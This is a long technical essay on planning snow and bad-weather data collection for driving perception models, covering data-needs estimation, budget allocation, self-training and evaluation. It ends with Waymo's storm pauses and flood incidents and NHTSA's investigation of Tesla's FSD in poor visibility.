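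If the floor is 10%, more data can reduce only the part above it. That part fell from 14 points to 7, so p is 0.5. It now has to fall from 7 points to 2, which takes 2,000 × (7/2)², or 24,500 frames.

| Assumed floor | Snowy frames needed for 12% error |
|---|---|
| None | 8,100 |
| 5% | 10,200 |
| 10% | 24,500 |
| 11% | 49,700 |
| 12% or more | No number is enough |

All of these curves pass exactly through both pilot results, so the team can't tell from the pilot which curve is right. But the budget depends on the unknown floor. If the team needs full pixel labels and each image takes 3.3 hours to label, as in the ACDC dataset, labeling 24,500 frames instead of 8,100 would take about 54,000 more hours.

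Small measurement errors can also change the estimate substantially. Even with no floor, it would be 5,300 frames if the second pilot result were 16%, and 14,100 if it were 18%.

A third measurement would help show whether the error has a floor, but it requires either a large test set or many more labelled frames. At 4,000 frames, the curve without a floor predicts an error of 14.3% and the one with a 10% floor predicts 14.9%. Telling them apart takes a test set of roughly 12,000 independent objects. At 8,000 frames, the predictions are 12.0% and 13.5%, and about 2,100 objects are enough, but by then the team has labelled nearly all the frames it would need if there were no floor.

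### Estimating data needs in rounds

On real learning curves too, a small error in predicted accuracy can accompany a large error in the estimated amount of data needed. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) fitted four kinds of curve to the accuracy of an image classifier trained on up to 600,000 photographs. The classifier needed 900,000 to reach 67% accuracy. The curves predicted its accuracy at that size to within 1 to 6%, but their estimates of the number of photographs needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

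They then simulated whole collection programmes, including one for segmentation on BDD100K. Most started with a tenth of the data. They then fitted a curve, added as much data as it predicted they would need, and repeated this for a limited number of rounds. Because a power law tends to underestimate how much data is needed, they also tried aiming for a slightly higher score than the real target. They tuned the size of this correction on a different dataset.

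Each figure in the table is the data collected on BDD100K divided by the data needed, for whichever target gave the lowest ratio. A ratio below 1 means the programme missed that target.

| Rounds allowed | Power law | Power law with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.48 |

Mahmood and colleagues recommend using the correction and collecting data in up to five rounds. A team that waits for fresh snow between rounds may need several years. Recording is usually much cheaper than labelling, so the team can instead record as many storms as possible in one winter and then label the recordings in rounds.

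A follow-up weighs the cost of data against the cost of failure. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, fit many curves to resampled pilot results, which gives a range of possible data needs instead of one number. Their method then chooses the amount that minimises

cost of new data + penalty × chance of missing the target

Suppose the team in the example thinks there is a 60% chance that 8,100 frames are enough and a 40% chance that it needs 24,500. Each new frame costs $5. Buying up to the larger number costs $82,000 more and removes a 40% chance of failure, so the extra frames are worth buying if failure would cost more than $205,000. If the team can buy in two rounds, it should start with the smaller number. The expected cost of reaching the target is then $63,300, compared with $112,500 for buying up to the larger number at once.

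On BDD100K with one round, this method missed the target in 12% of simulations, compared with 77% for the plain power law. When it met the target, it spent about three times the minimum on average. With five rounds, it never missed the target and spent 35% more than the minimum.

In both papers, the new data come from the same distribution as the old. A curve from a pilot in one mild winter may fit the rest of that winter but badly underestimate the next.

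Some results on medical images are more encouraging for small pilots. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), the slope of the learning curve at about 50 chest X-rays correlated strongly with the accuracy at which the curve plateaued. That may be enough to rank tasks by difficulty, but a budget requires a precise number. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) fits curves that include a ceiling on accuracy, which makes it possible to estimate whether a target is feasible and how many labels it would take. Even the assumption of a smooth curve may not hold. The subtitle of *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, describes them as "more ill-behaved than previously thought".

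### How Slice Tuner splits a budget

A team usually has several weak conditions and one budget. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, describe a method for dividing it among slices, which for a driving team could be clear weather, rain, snow and fog:

1. Train the model on random subsets of the data of different sizes, and measure its loss on each slice's validation examples. Loss is a measure of error that also penalises misplaced confidence.
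2. Fit a power law, loss = b × n^(−a), to each slice. Larger subsets get more weight, because results from small ones are noisy.
3. Find the purchase that minimises the objective below without exceeding the budget. The price of an example can differ between slices.
4. If the purchase would change the balance between the slices too much, scale it down.
5. Collect the data, fit the curves again, loosen the limit on balance if desired, and repeat until the money runs out.

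The objective adds up the predicted losses and a penalty for slices that do worse than average:

Σ predicted loss + λ × Σ max(0, predicted loss / average loss − 1)

A higher λ directs more of the budget to the slices with the highest losses.

The limit in step 4 is on the change in the ratio of the largest slice's size to the smallest's. Suppose a team has 3,000 clear frames and 1,000 snowy ones, a ratio of 3, and calculates that it should buy 2,000 more snowy frames, which would lower the ratio to 1. If the first round allows a change of only 1, the team buys 500 snowy frames, lowering the ratio to 2, and then fits new curves before spending the rest of its budget. This guards against a bad early estimate and against data from one slice changing the results for another.

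Tae and Whang compared Slice Tuner with collecting equal amounts of data for every slice. With 3,000 extra images of clothing, equal amounts cut the average loss from 0.472 to 0.355, while Slice Tuner cut it to 0.341. Slice Tuner's larger benefit was making losses more even across slices. The average gap between a slice's loss and the overall loss fell from 0.283 to 0.230 with equal amounts and to 0.173 with Slice Tuner. For photographs of faces, Slice Tuner's advantage in loss was close to the noise, at 0.547 against 0.554 with equal amounts.

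The method has three limitations for winter driving:

- It needs examples from every slice to fit a curve, and the experiments used 500 validation examples per slice. A missing condition therefore needs a pilot first.
- Its curves have no floor, so it may keep buying snowy frames that can't help much. Fitting the curves again after each round reduces this problem.
- Each frame must belong to exactly one slice, so snow at night needs a slice of its own.

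### What to vary

A frame count treats 2,000 frames from one storm and 2,000 from 20 storms as equal. They aren't, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. By the effective-sample formula, with a correlation of 0.1 within a drive, 500 frames from each of four drives are worth about 39 independent frames. Taking 20 frames from each of 100 drives gives about 690. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the value of training data, but the direction is clear. A recording plan should vary at least four things:

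| Vary | Examples | Risk if it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Storms | Dry powder, wet snow near freezing | The model learns one storm's flakes and light |
| Places | City centre, suburb, motorway | The model learns the streets |
| Times of day | Noon, dusk, night | Snow in darkness stays missing |
| Snow types | Falling, settled, both | Nobody can tell which type causes the errors |

The last row follows from the Michigan results, in which detection was better in heavier snowfall. Yang and Bos warn that broad categories of weather severity can misrepresent a detector's robustness. Recording falling and settled snow separately makes it possible to measure the effect of each.

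A team can compare predicted gains to decide which factor to prioritize. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025), which studies robots that learn from demonstrations, fits a separate curve for each factor and uses it to predict the gain from collecting K more examples. One strategy spends the whole budget on the factor with the largest predicted gain. Another divides the budget in proportion to the gains. If a detector would gain 4 points from more night recordings, 3 from new storms, 2 from new places and 1 from wet snow, a proportional split of 1,000 frames is 400, 300, 200 and 100. The proportional split offers some protection against wrong predictions, though it gains slightly less when they are right.

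Some groups need no extra data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. For chest X-rays, the share of older patients made no difference to accuracy on those patients. For skin photographs, the model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training data included none from that source.

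Alloula and colleagues argue that the difference depends on how the pretrained model represents the groups. They measure how much the groups' features differ with the total variation distance, ε, which is 0 if images with the same label have the same feature distribution in both groups and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For a yes-or-no classifier built on fixed features, they prove that changing the mix of groups can change one group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, a group's accuracy can change by at most 5 points.

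In tests by Alloula and colleagues, differences in how a picture was taken separated the groups more than patients' age or sex did, and balancing the data mattered more for those differences. Snow changes the picture itself, so balancing probably matters for it too, though perhaps less for a model built on features that stay stable in snow. A team would still have to check this on a small set of labelled snowy frames, because estimates of ε are noisy for small samples and Alloula and colleagues studied X-rays, skin images and text.

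### Finding rare scenes in fleet recordings

Cars in service record far more data than anyone can label. If one frame in 1,000 shows a pedestrian beside a snowbank, labelling 2,000 random frames will produce about two examples. Fleet mining means searching the recordings for such scenes and labelling mainly those.

HiBug2, Chen and colleagues' method for finding groups of errors, also selects new training images. It ranks the groups by how badly the model does on them, tags every image in an unlabelled pool with the attributes that define those groups, and picks images that match the worst groups first. As described earlier, images chosen this way improved a detector much more than random ones did. The comparison used KITTI, which has no snow, so it doesn't show how well the method works in winter.

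Uncertainty estimates can also guide the search for new data. Waslander told Changing Lanes that his group's detectors estimate the uncertainty of every number that defines a bounding box, such as a car's length when only its front is visible. Engineers use these estimates to find the causes of failures and then try to improve training in those areas.

In active learning, the model scores the unlabelled data, annotators label the examples that seem most useful, and the process repeats with the retrained model. A related approach selects whole recordings. *Efficient Active Training for Deep LiDAR Odometry* (2025) applies it to networks that estimate a car's movement from successive LiDAR scans, and tests them on eight snowy sequences from Michigan's WADS dataset that were absent from training. Training on a selected 52% of the training sequences gave better results than training on a random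 52% or on all of them. But random selection still gave better results in about 23% of the results for certain sequences, and on WADS a selected 38% sometimes did slightly better than the selected 52%.

Few papers report how many labels active learning saves. According to *The Speed-up Factor* (2026), only 26 of 449 surveyed papers used experiments that stopped when the model reached a target performance. The rest are little help to a team that wants to know whether it can label 5,000 frames instead of 8,000.

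Selecting frames by model uncertainty is particularly likely to cause two problems in snow. Much of the labeling budget may go to frames that nobody could label, such as those from a caked lens. The method may also miss confident errors, such as a snowbank that the model mistakes for a car. Reserving part of the budget for random snowy frames can reveal these confident errors, and it provides a baseline for checking whether uncertainty-based selection works better than random selection.

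### Learning from unlabelled snow

Waslander's group hopes to avoid much of the labelling. He told Changing Lanes that it did not want to spend two years labelling winter data "everywhere we go". In the approach he described, which was still a research direction, human drivers across a fleet would collect recordings, and the networks would use them without labels to refine what they had already learned.

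The usual technique is self-training. An existing model labels the new recordings, and the team trains a new model on the confident labels. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 cars and 100 car-shaped snowbanks. The old model confidently finds 700 of the cars and mistakes 40 snowbanks for cars. The new model then trains on 740 car labels, about 5% of which are wrong. Worse, it learns that the other 300 cars are background, unless the team excludes doubtful regions from training.

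Results from 2025 and 2026 show that this can work well when the first model is good:

- Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced nine-tenths of their snow labels with machine labels at no cost in accuracy, but their first model had already trained on labelled snow.
- Gohari and colleagues (2026) used a large pretrained model to label bad-weather images, which substantially improved a small detector.
- The segmentation method of Li and colleagues (2026) matched a 2021 network trained on ACDC's labels without using those labels itself, though it recognised sky much less accurately than an earlier method.

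Adaptation can make one class worse even when the average is high, as the sky errors show. It can also lower the average, as it did in the SHIFT simulator's fog. A team can't detect either problem without labels from the new condition.

Test-time adaptation changes the model while the car is driving. A common version adjusts some of the network's parameters to make its predictions on incoming frames more confident. This can reinforce mistakes. If the network gives a snowbank a 60% chance of being a car, the adjustment may raise this to 90%. A car waiting at a red light also receives hundreds of nearly identical frames, and the model may adapt to that one view.

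In the SHIFT experiments, adjusting the network on every frame caused a lasting loss of accuracy in the original conditions. Adapting during a drive also raises a safety objection, because independent testers approve a particular model and after an hour of adaptation the car is running a different one. Adapting the model between drives and testing it before release avoids this, but the model then can't adapt to a storm as it happens.

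### When added data does harm

Adding snow to the training data can make a system worse in clear weather. In the running example, a detector had an error of 5% in clear weather and 30% in snow. Suppose adding snow data cuts the snow error to 15% but raises the clear-weather error to 6%. With snow at 4% of the year's driving, the yearly error rises from 6.0% to 6.4%. In January, with snow at 40%, it falls from 15% to 9.6%. Whether the change helps depends on the season, so a team has to measure the error in both kinds of weather.

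Hospitals face a similar problem when they pool their records. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. They evaluated the models by AUC, the chance that a patient who died received a higher risk score than one who survived. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

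More data usually helps if it resembles the deployment data, but data from elsewhere can make the training set less representative of deployment. If a team has 2,000 local snowy frames with a distance of 0.1 from local winter driving and adds 18,000 foreign ones with a distance of 0.5, the training set becomes ten times larger, but its average distance rises from 0.1 to 0.46.

To choose which hospitals to add, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one hospital's records from another's. The harder this was, the more similar they judged the hospitals to be. At hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding the similar hospitals also lowered accuracy from 75% to 50% for the patient group with the worst results, although that group was small. Overall, the similarity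 score correlated only weakly with performance (−0.30).

Rolf and colleagues saw the same effect in skin photographs. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving it out raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

In driving, *ReaLiTy and LADS* reports that a detector trained on half clear and half snowy scans did worse in snow than one trained on snowy scans alone. The paper's explanation is that the clear scans diluted what the detector learned about snow. Training on fewer snowy scans could also explain the result.

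Removing information sometimes helps. Waslander's group trained a network on camera and LiDAR data from night drives, and it performed better when they replaced the camera images with black ones. The network learned to ignore the camera and rely on the LiDAR. It learned this more slowly with the real images because headlights and other lights still provided some information. The same method might help when snow covers the lens, but a car that ignores its camera also loses the information from traffic lights and signs.

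The best-supported remedy is to keep training on the old data along with the new. HRNet lost no accuracy on Cityscapes when it was trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together, and the even mix of clear and snowy labels in CADC+ worked well in both kinds of weather. Fine-tuning only on new winter frames saves computing time but creates an easily avoidable risk of losing accuracy in the original conditions.

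### Testing on a held-out winter

Suppose a team labels 24,500 snowy frames, holds back a random tenth for testing and measures an error of 11% on that tenth. This is a poor estimate of the error next winter, because nearly every test frame closely resembles one in the training data.

| Source of the test frames | What the training data may share with them |
|---|---|
| Random frames from the training drives | The same street a fraction of a second earlier |
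| Other drives in the same storms | The same snow, light and traffic |
| Other storms in the same winter | The same snowbanks, roadworks and camera settings |
| Another winter | Mainly the places |

A team with two winters of recordings should train on one and test on the other. If it plans to expand to new cities, it should also hold out a city.

The team should choose the test frames at random within each condition. Frames picked by active learning overrepresent cases that are difficult for the model and would exaggerate its error. Gohari and colleagues built a more balanced test set by taking 30 images from each of 25 combinations of route and conditions, six from each of five cameras, and spacing them out in time where they could. Equal numbers allow a fair comparison between conditions, but a team estimating the error for a whole winter would have to weight each condition by how often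 it occurs. Gohari and colleagues also preferred images with at least one object in them, whereas a test of false alarms needs many images of empty streets.

Even a whole winter provides only a small sample of storms. Suppose the held-out winter has eight storms, and the model's error across them averages 11% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 14%, so the team can't claim to have met its 12% target. With the same average and spread, it would need about 46 storms to make that claim with 95% confidence.

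Showing that the new data helped is easier, because the team can run the old and new models on the same eight storms and compare them storm by storm. If the error falls by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points across storms, the interval for the improvement is about 5.5 to 10.5 points. The team should also run both models on a clear-weather test set, in case the improvement in snow has reduced accuracy in clear weather.

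The held-out winter is a valid test only as long as the team doesn't use it to make decisions. If engineers study the model's failures from that winter and record new data to fix them, the next model will have been tuned to those storms, and they will need a later winter to test it.

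## The winter and storm record of driverless cars in service

Running driverless cars all year tests the perception model along with the rest of the operation, including the brakes, the sensor heaters and the staff who decide when to stop the service. The record so far covers floods, fog and glare more than snow, because robotaxis have operated mostly in warm cities.

### Waymo's winter programme

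Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described its preparations for snow in an October 2025 blog post, *Creating an all-weather Driver*. The post divides the work into four steps, and everything in the list is the company's own claim:

1. Waymo sorts winter into types. The post's illustration shows icy streets, well-ploughed roads, tyre tracks, light dustings, falling snow and slush. The company says it has driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, in upstate New York, the Sierra Nevada and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.
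2. It builds one system for all cities, with cameras, radar and LiDAR. Heaters and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and the car slows down when it detects poor grip.
3. It tests the system on public roads, on closed courses where cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation. One simulated scene puts snow on Bourbon Street in New Orleans.
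4. It opens service in a city with rules about when the cars will run, based on local conditions.

The post doesn't give an error rate in snow, a breakdown of the miles by type of snow, a snowfall limit at which the cars stop, or how many of the miles the cars drove without a person at the wheel.

Waymo's mileage is large by research standards for training data. Even 20,000 miles would be about 32 times the distance that the CADC teams drove over two winters to find 33 km of harsh snow, though many of Waymo's miles may have been driven in light dustings.

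The mileage is too small to prove safety. Suppose it was 50,000 miles without a crash. With no crashes in n miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is about 3/n per mile, which here is one crash per 16,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have about 60 crashes over the million miles of a 100-day winter. The true rate is probably much lower, but 50,000 miles is too few to establish that. Waymo therefore has to rely on closed courses and simulation for much of its safety case, and simulators often leave out effects such as snow on parked cars.

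If Waymo's heaters can keep its sensors clear of the kind of icing that kept interrupting the Michigan Tech recordings, they remove a source of error that more training data cannot fix. The post gives no test results for the heaters.

### Denver and Detroit

Waymo opened to the public in Denver on 1 September 2026 (Blyn, 2026, *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*). The company had been testing and mapping there since September 2025 (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*), which gave it a winter to collect local data. By late August 2026, dozens of its new Ojai vehicles had been carrying employees for just over a month. The service area covers most of the city.

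The Denver service began in late summer, so its first winter with paying passengers starts in late 2026. During the city's 2019 driverless shuttle trial, sensors malfunctioned in snow and heavy rain.

Waymo has started driving in Detroit without anyone at the wheel but was still in a test phase in October, according to Kast and Grainer's *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (2026). Tesla has also brought robotaxis to the city. On 10 November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) treated the region's snow and ice as a test both companies had yet to face.

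Differences between Tesla's and Waymo's records in Detroit will be hard to attribute to their sensors, even though Tesla relies on cameras alone while Waymo adds radar and LiDAR. The two fleets may drive on different streets and stop for different weather, and their software also differs in many ways. If one company keeps its cars running through a snowstorm and the other parks them, the one that kept driving may have more crashes even if its cars perceive snow better.

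### Cars in flood water

Waymo's best-documented failures in bad weather involve water. On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, a flood swept an empty Waymo car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*).

Waymo then recalled its software in 3,791 vehicles and reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car was on a road with a 40 mph speed limit when it detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going. The report describes the defect as a tendency, on faster roads, to "slow but not stop" for such water.

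On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported that engineers were still working on a permanent software fix.

On 20 May, a month after Waymo had applied those restrictions to the whole recalled fleet, another empty car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The next day, Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already paused service in San Antonio. The Atlanta road may have fallen outside the restrictions, or the storm may have flooded it before any control took effect.

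On 18 November 2026, floodwater spouted from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco and covered two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only passable lanes, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported traffic jams around several of the company's cars. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), a registry entry compiled from other sources, one car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, and the suspension began at about 11 a.m. According to the same entry, Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand.

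The car on Oak Street stopped before the water, as the San Antonio car should have done. For the drivers behind it, stopping was still a failure. A human driver might have backed up, changed lanes or followed the car ahead through the shallow edge. It is also unclear whether Waymo's software had improved since April, because the recall concerned faster roads and the car might have stopped on a city street even then.

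### Deciding when to stop the service

Waymo's reported weather pauses started at different stages of a storm:

| Start of pause | Area | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | A flash flood warning early that morning |
| 21 May 2026 | Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston | Severe weather, a day after the Atlanta car got stuck |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Heavy rain and flooding, with cars already stuck |
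| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecasts of storms and very high tides |

KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports the Christmas pause. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) confirms the cause of the 18 November pause.

Waymo announced the last pause on a Sunday and began it at 4 a.m. on Monday. The company cited "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The tides were due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, and the mayor thanked Waymo for pausing. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that the pause had no set end.

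A company that pauses service early will lose some days when its cars could have run safely. Suppose a day's pause costs $100,000 and a day of driving into floods costs $1 million in stranded cars, blocked streets and lost trust. The company should then pause whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. At exactly 10%, nine out of ten pauses will prove unnecessary, so a string of pauses on days that stayed dry would not show that the company was too cautious.

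To decide when to pause service, a company also needs to know the weather where its cars are. Waymo (2022) explained that ordinary weather stations often can't provide this, since many are at airports and conditions can change over the short distance between San Francisco's airport and the Sunset district. Another station, on Mount Umunhum, is at 3,553 feet. Most Bay Area clouds form between 1,500 and 2,500 feet, so the station is usually above the weather that the cars drive through. Waymo fills the gaps by using its own cars as mobile weather stations, but this works only while some of them are driving, so it has less local data once it has parked the fleet.

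Snow is harder to wait out than a flood. In the earlier example of a northern city, snow fell during 6% of service hours but lay on the ground during 25%. A company that waited for bare streets, instead of stopping only while snow was falling, could therefore lose a quarter of its hours over the year rather than 6%. Nearly all of those hours would be in winter, when people have the most reason to want a ride. Ploughing would reduce the loss on main roads, but many trips start or end on side streets.

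Pausing service can't protect a car that is already on the road when a street floods or a snow squall arrives. That car has to detect the problem itself and find somewhere safe to stop, which the car on Oak Street failed to do.

### The investigation of Tesla's software in poor visibility

The most detailed public case about a perception system in bad conditions concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which still needs a driver. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It uses only cameras to detect the road ahead.

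NHTSA opened its investigation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged drove into sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which TTNews noted could lead the agency to seek a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, and the death toll was still one. The opening document for the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raised the number of vehicles under investigation to about 3.2 million and listed six more incidents that might be related.

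In 2024 NHTSA asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. It now also asks a more specific question, whether the system detects when its cameras' view has deteriorated and warns the driver in time. Tesla introduced software for this purpose when it began dropping radar in mid-2021, and NHTSA calls it the degradation detection system. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, so an alert that late is almost useless.

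According to NHTSA's summary of the first phase, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead, or never detected it, in each of the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses. In these same crashes, the software meant to detect poor perception gave no warning or gave it too late.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. In April 2025 the company said that a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the loss of performance in glare. Such processing could recover detail that earlier software discarded, but not a vehicle that thick dust has hidden from the camera, which is why a second kind of sensor matters.

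On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, with a deadline of 12 August. Several in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) resemble the coverage audit described earlier:

- How many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust do the training, validation and test data for the detection system contain?
- How often does the system raise correct and false alarms, and how often does it miss a degraded view?
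- How far away can FSD detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare?
- How long does it take to recognise poor visibility, and how long after that does it alert the driver?

The agency also asked about changes that reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking, and about what Tesla gave up in exchange. In 2024, for example, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

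A detector that catches more of the dangerous conditions may also raise more false alarms. If visibility were dangerously poor in 10 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, a sensitive detector might catch 9 of those minutes but also raise a false alarm in 100 others. Only about one alert in 12 would be genuine, and drivers might learn to ignore the alerts. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms to 10, making more than a third of the alerts genuine. But if it also cut the correct alerts to 6, the system would miss four dangerous minutes instead of one. NHTSA needs the actual counts to judge whether Tesla made a reasonable choice.

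Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA also asked whether each statement matches what the system has done in testing or on the road. The agency requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone.

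The July letter left the case open, with no recall. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers confidential, so the counts of fog and glare examples may never become public.

### What pauses do to safety statistics

A driverless fleet that parks during storms has no storm crashes, but the human drivers it is compared with keep driving. Waymo (2019) cited a US Department of Transportation estimate that weather contributes to 21% of US crashes each year, which can be used to estimate how much pausing could improve a fleet's crash record relative to that of human drivers.

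Suppose bad weather accounts for 21% of human crashes and 10% of human miles. The other 79% of crashes happen over 90% of the miles, so the human crash rate in good weather is 0.79 / 0.90, or 88% of the overall rate. A robotaxi that drove exactly as safely as a person but stayed parked in bad weather would look 12% safer than the human average. Even if bad-weather miles were close to zero, with the same share of crashes, the apparent advantage would be only about 21%.

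Weather pauses alone therefore can't explain a very large safety advantage, at least where the national estimate applies. The effect in San Francisco is probably smaller than 12%, because Waymo drives in ordinary rain and fog and stops only for the worst storms. It could be much larger in Detroit in January. But the overall crash rate of a fleet that has hardly driven in snow is almost no evidence of how safely it drives in snow, even if the overall comparison is fair.

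Pausing service also shifts some risk elsewhere. A person who can't get a robotaxi may stay at home, take a bus or drive through the storm. If the aim is to reduce injuries across a city, any crashes on those extra drives should count against the pause, but they won't appear in the company's figures.

### Finding out which part failed

An incident report usually describes what the car did and seldom explains why. The flood and Tesla cases differ a good deal in how much they reveal:

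| Case | Did the car detect the hazard? | What happened next | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, April 2026 | Yes, as water it might not be able to cross | The car slowed and drove on | Planning |
| Atlanta, May 2026 | Unknown | The car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck | Unknown |
| Oak Street, November 2026 | Probably, since it stopped | The car blocked a lane | Planning, or the decision to keep operating |
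| Additional Tesla crashes | It lost or never detected a vehicle ahead | The driver got a late warning or none | Perception and the detection of poor visibility |

Even the San Antonio incident is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The car detected the water but may have lacked an accurate estimate of its depth, which might have made it stop. More flood recordings would help improve depth estimates, but they would do little for a planner that receives a correct warning and continues anyway. A company that responded to every flood incident by collecting images could therefore spend money on the wrong part of the system.

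In snow, poor tyre grip is another possible cause of a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) detects a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and starts braking half a second later. On dry asphalt, braking at 7 m/s², it stops in about 24 metres, but on packed snow, braking at only 2 m/s², it needs about 64 metres and hits the pedestrian.

Perception worked equally well both times. An investigator could still blame the perception system for not detecting the pedestrian from 64 metres, the tyres, or the planner for driving too fast for the surface, since the same car would have stopped within 40 metres at 11.7 metres per second (42 km/h). To tell these causes apart, the investigator needs to know when the car first detected the pedestrian, how much grip it estimated and how much it actually had, none of which appears in a police report or a bystander's video.

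Even if crash counts were sorted by weather, calculating crash rates would also require knowing how far the cars drove in that weather. Nine Tesla crashes would mean one per million miles if FSD had covered 9 million miles in poor visibility, and one per 100 million if it had covered 900 million. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.
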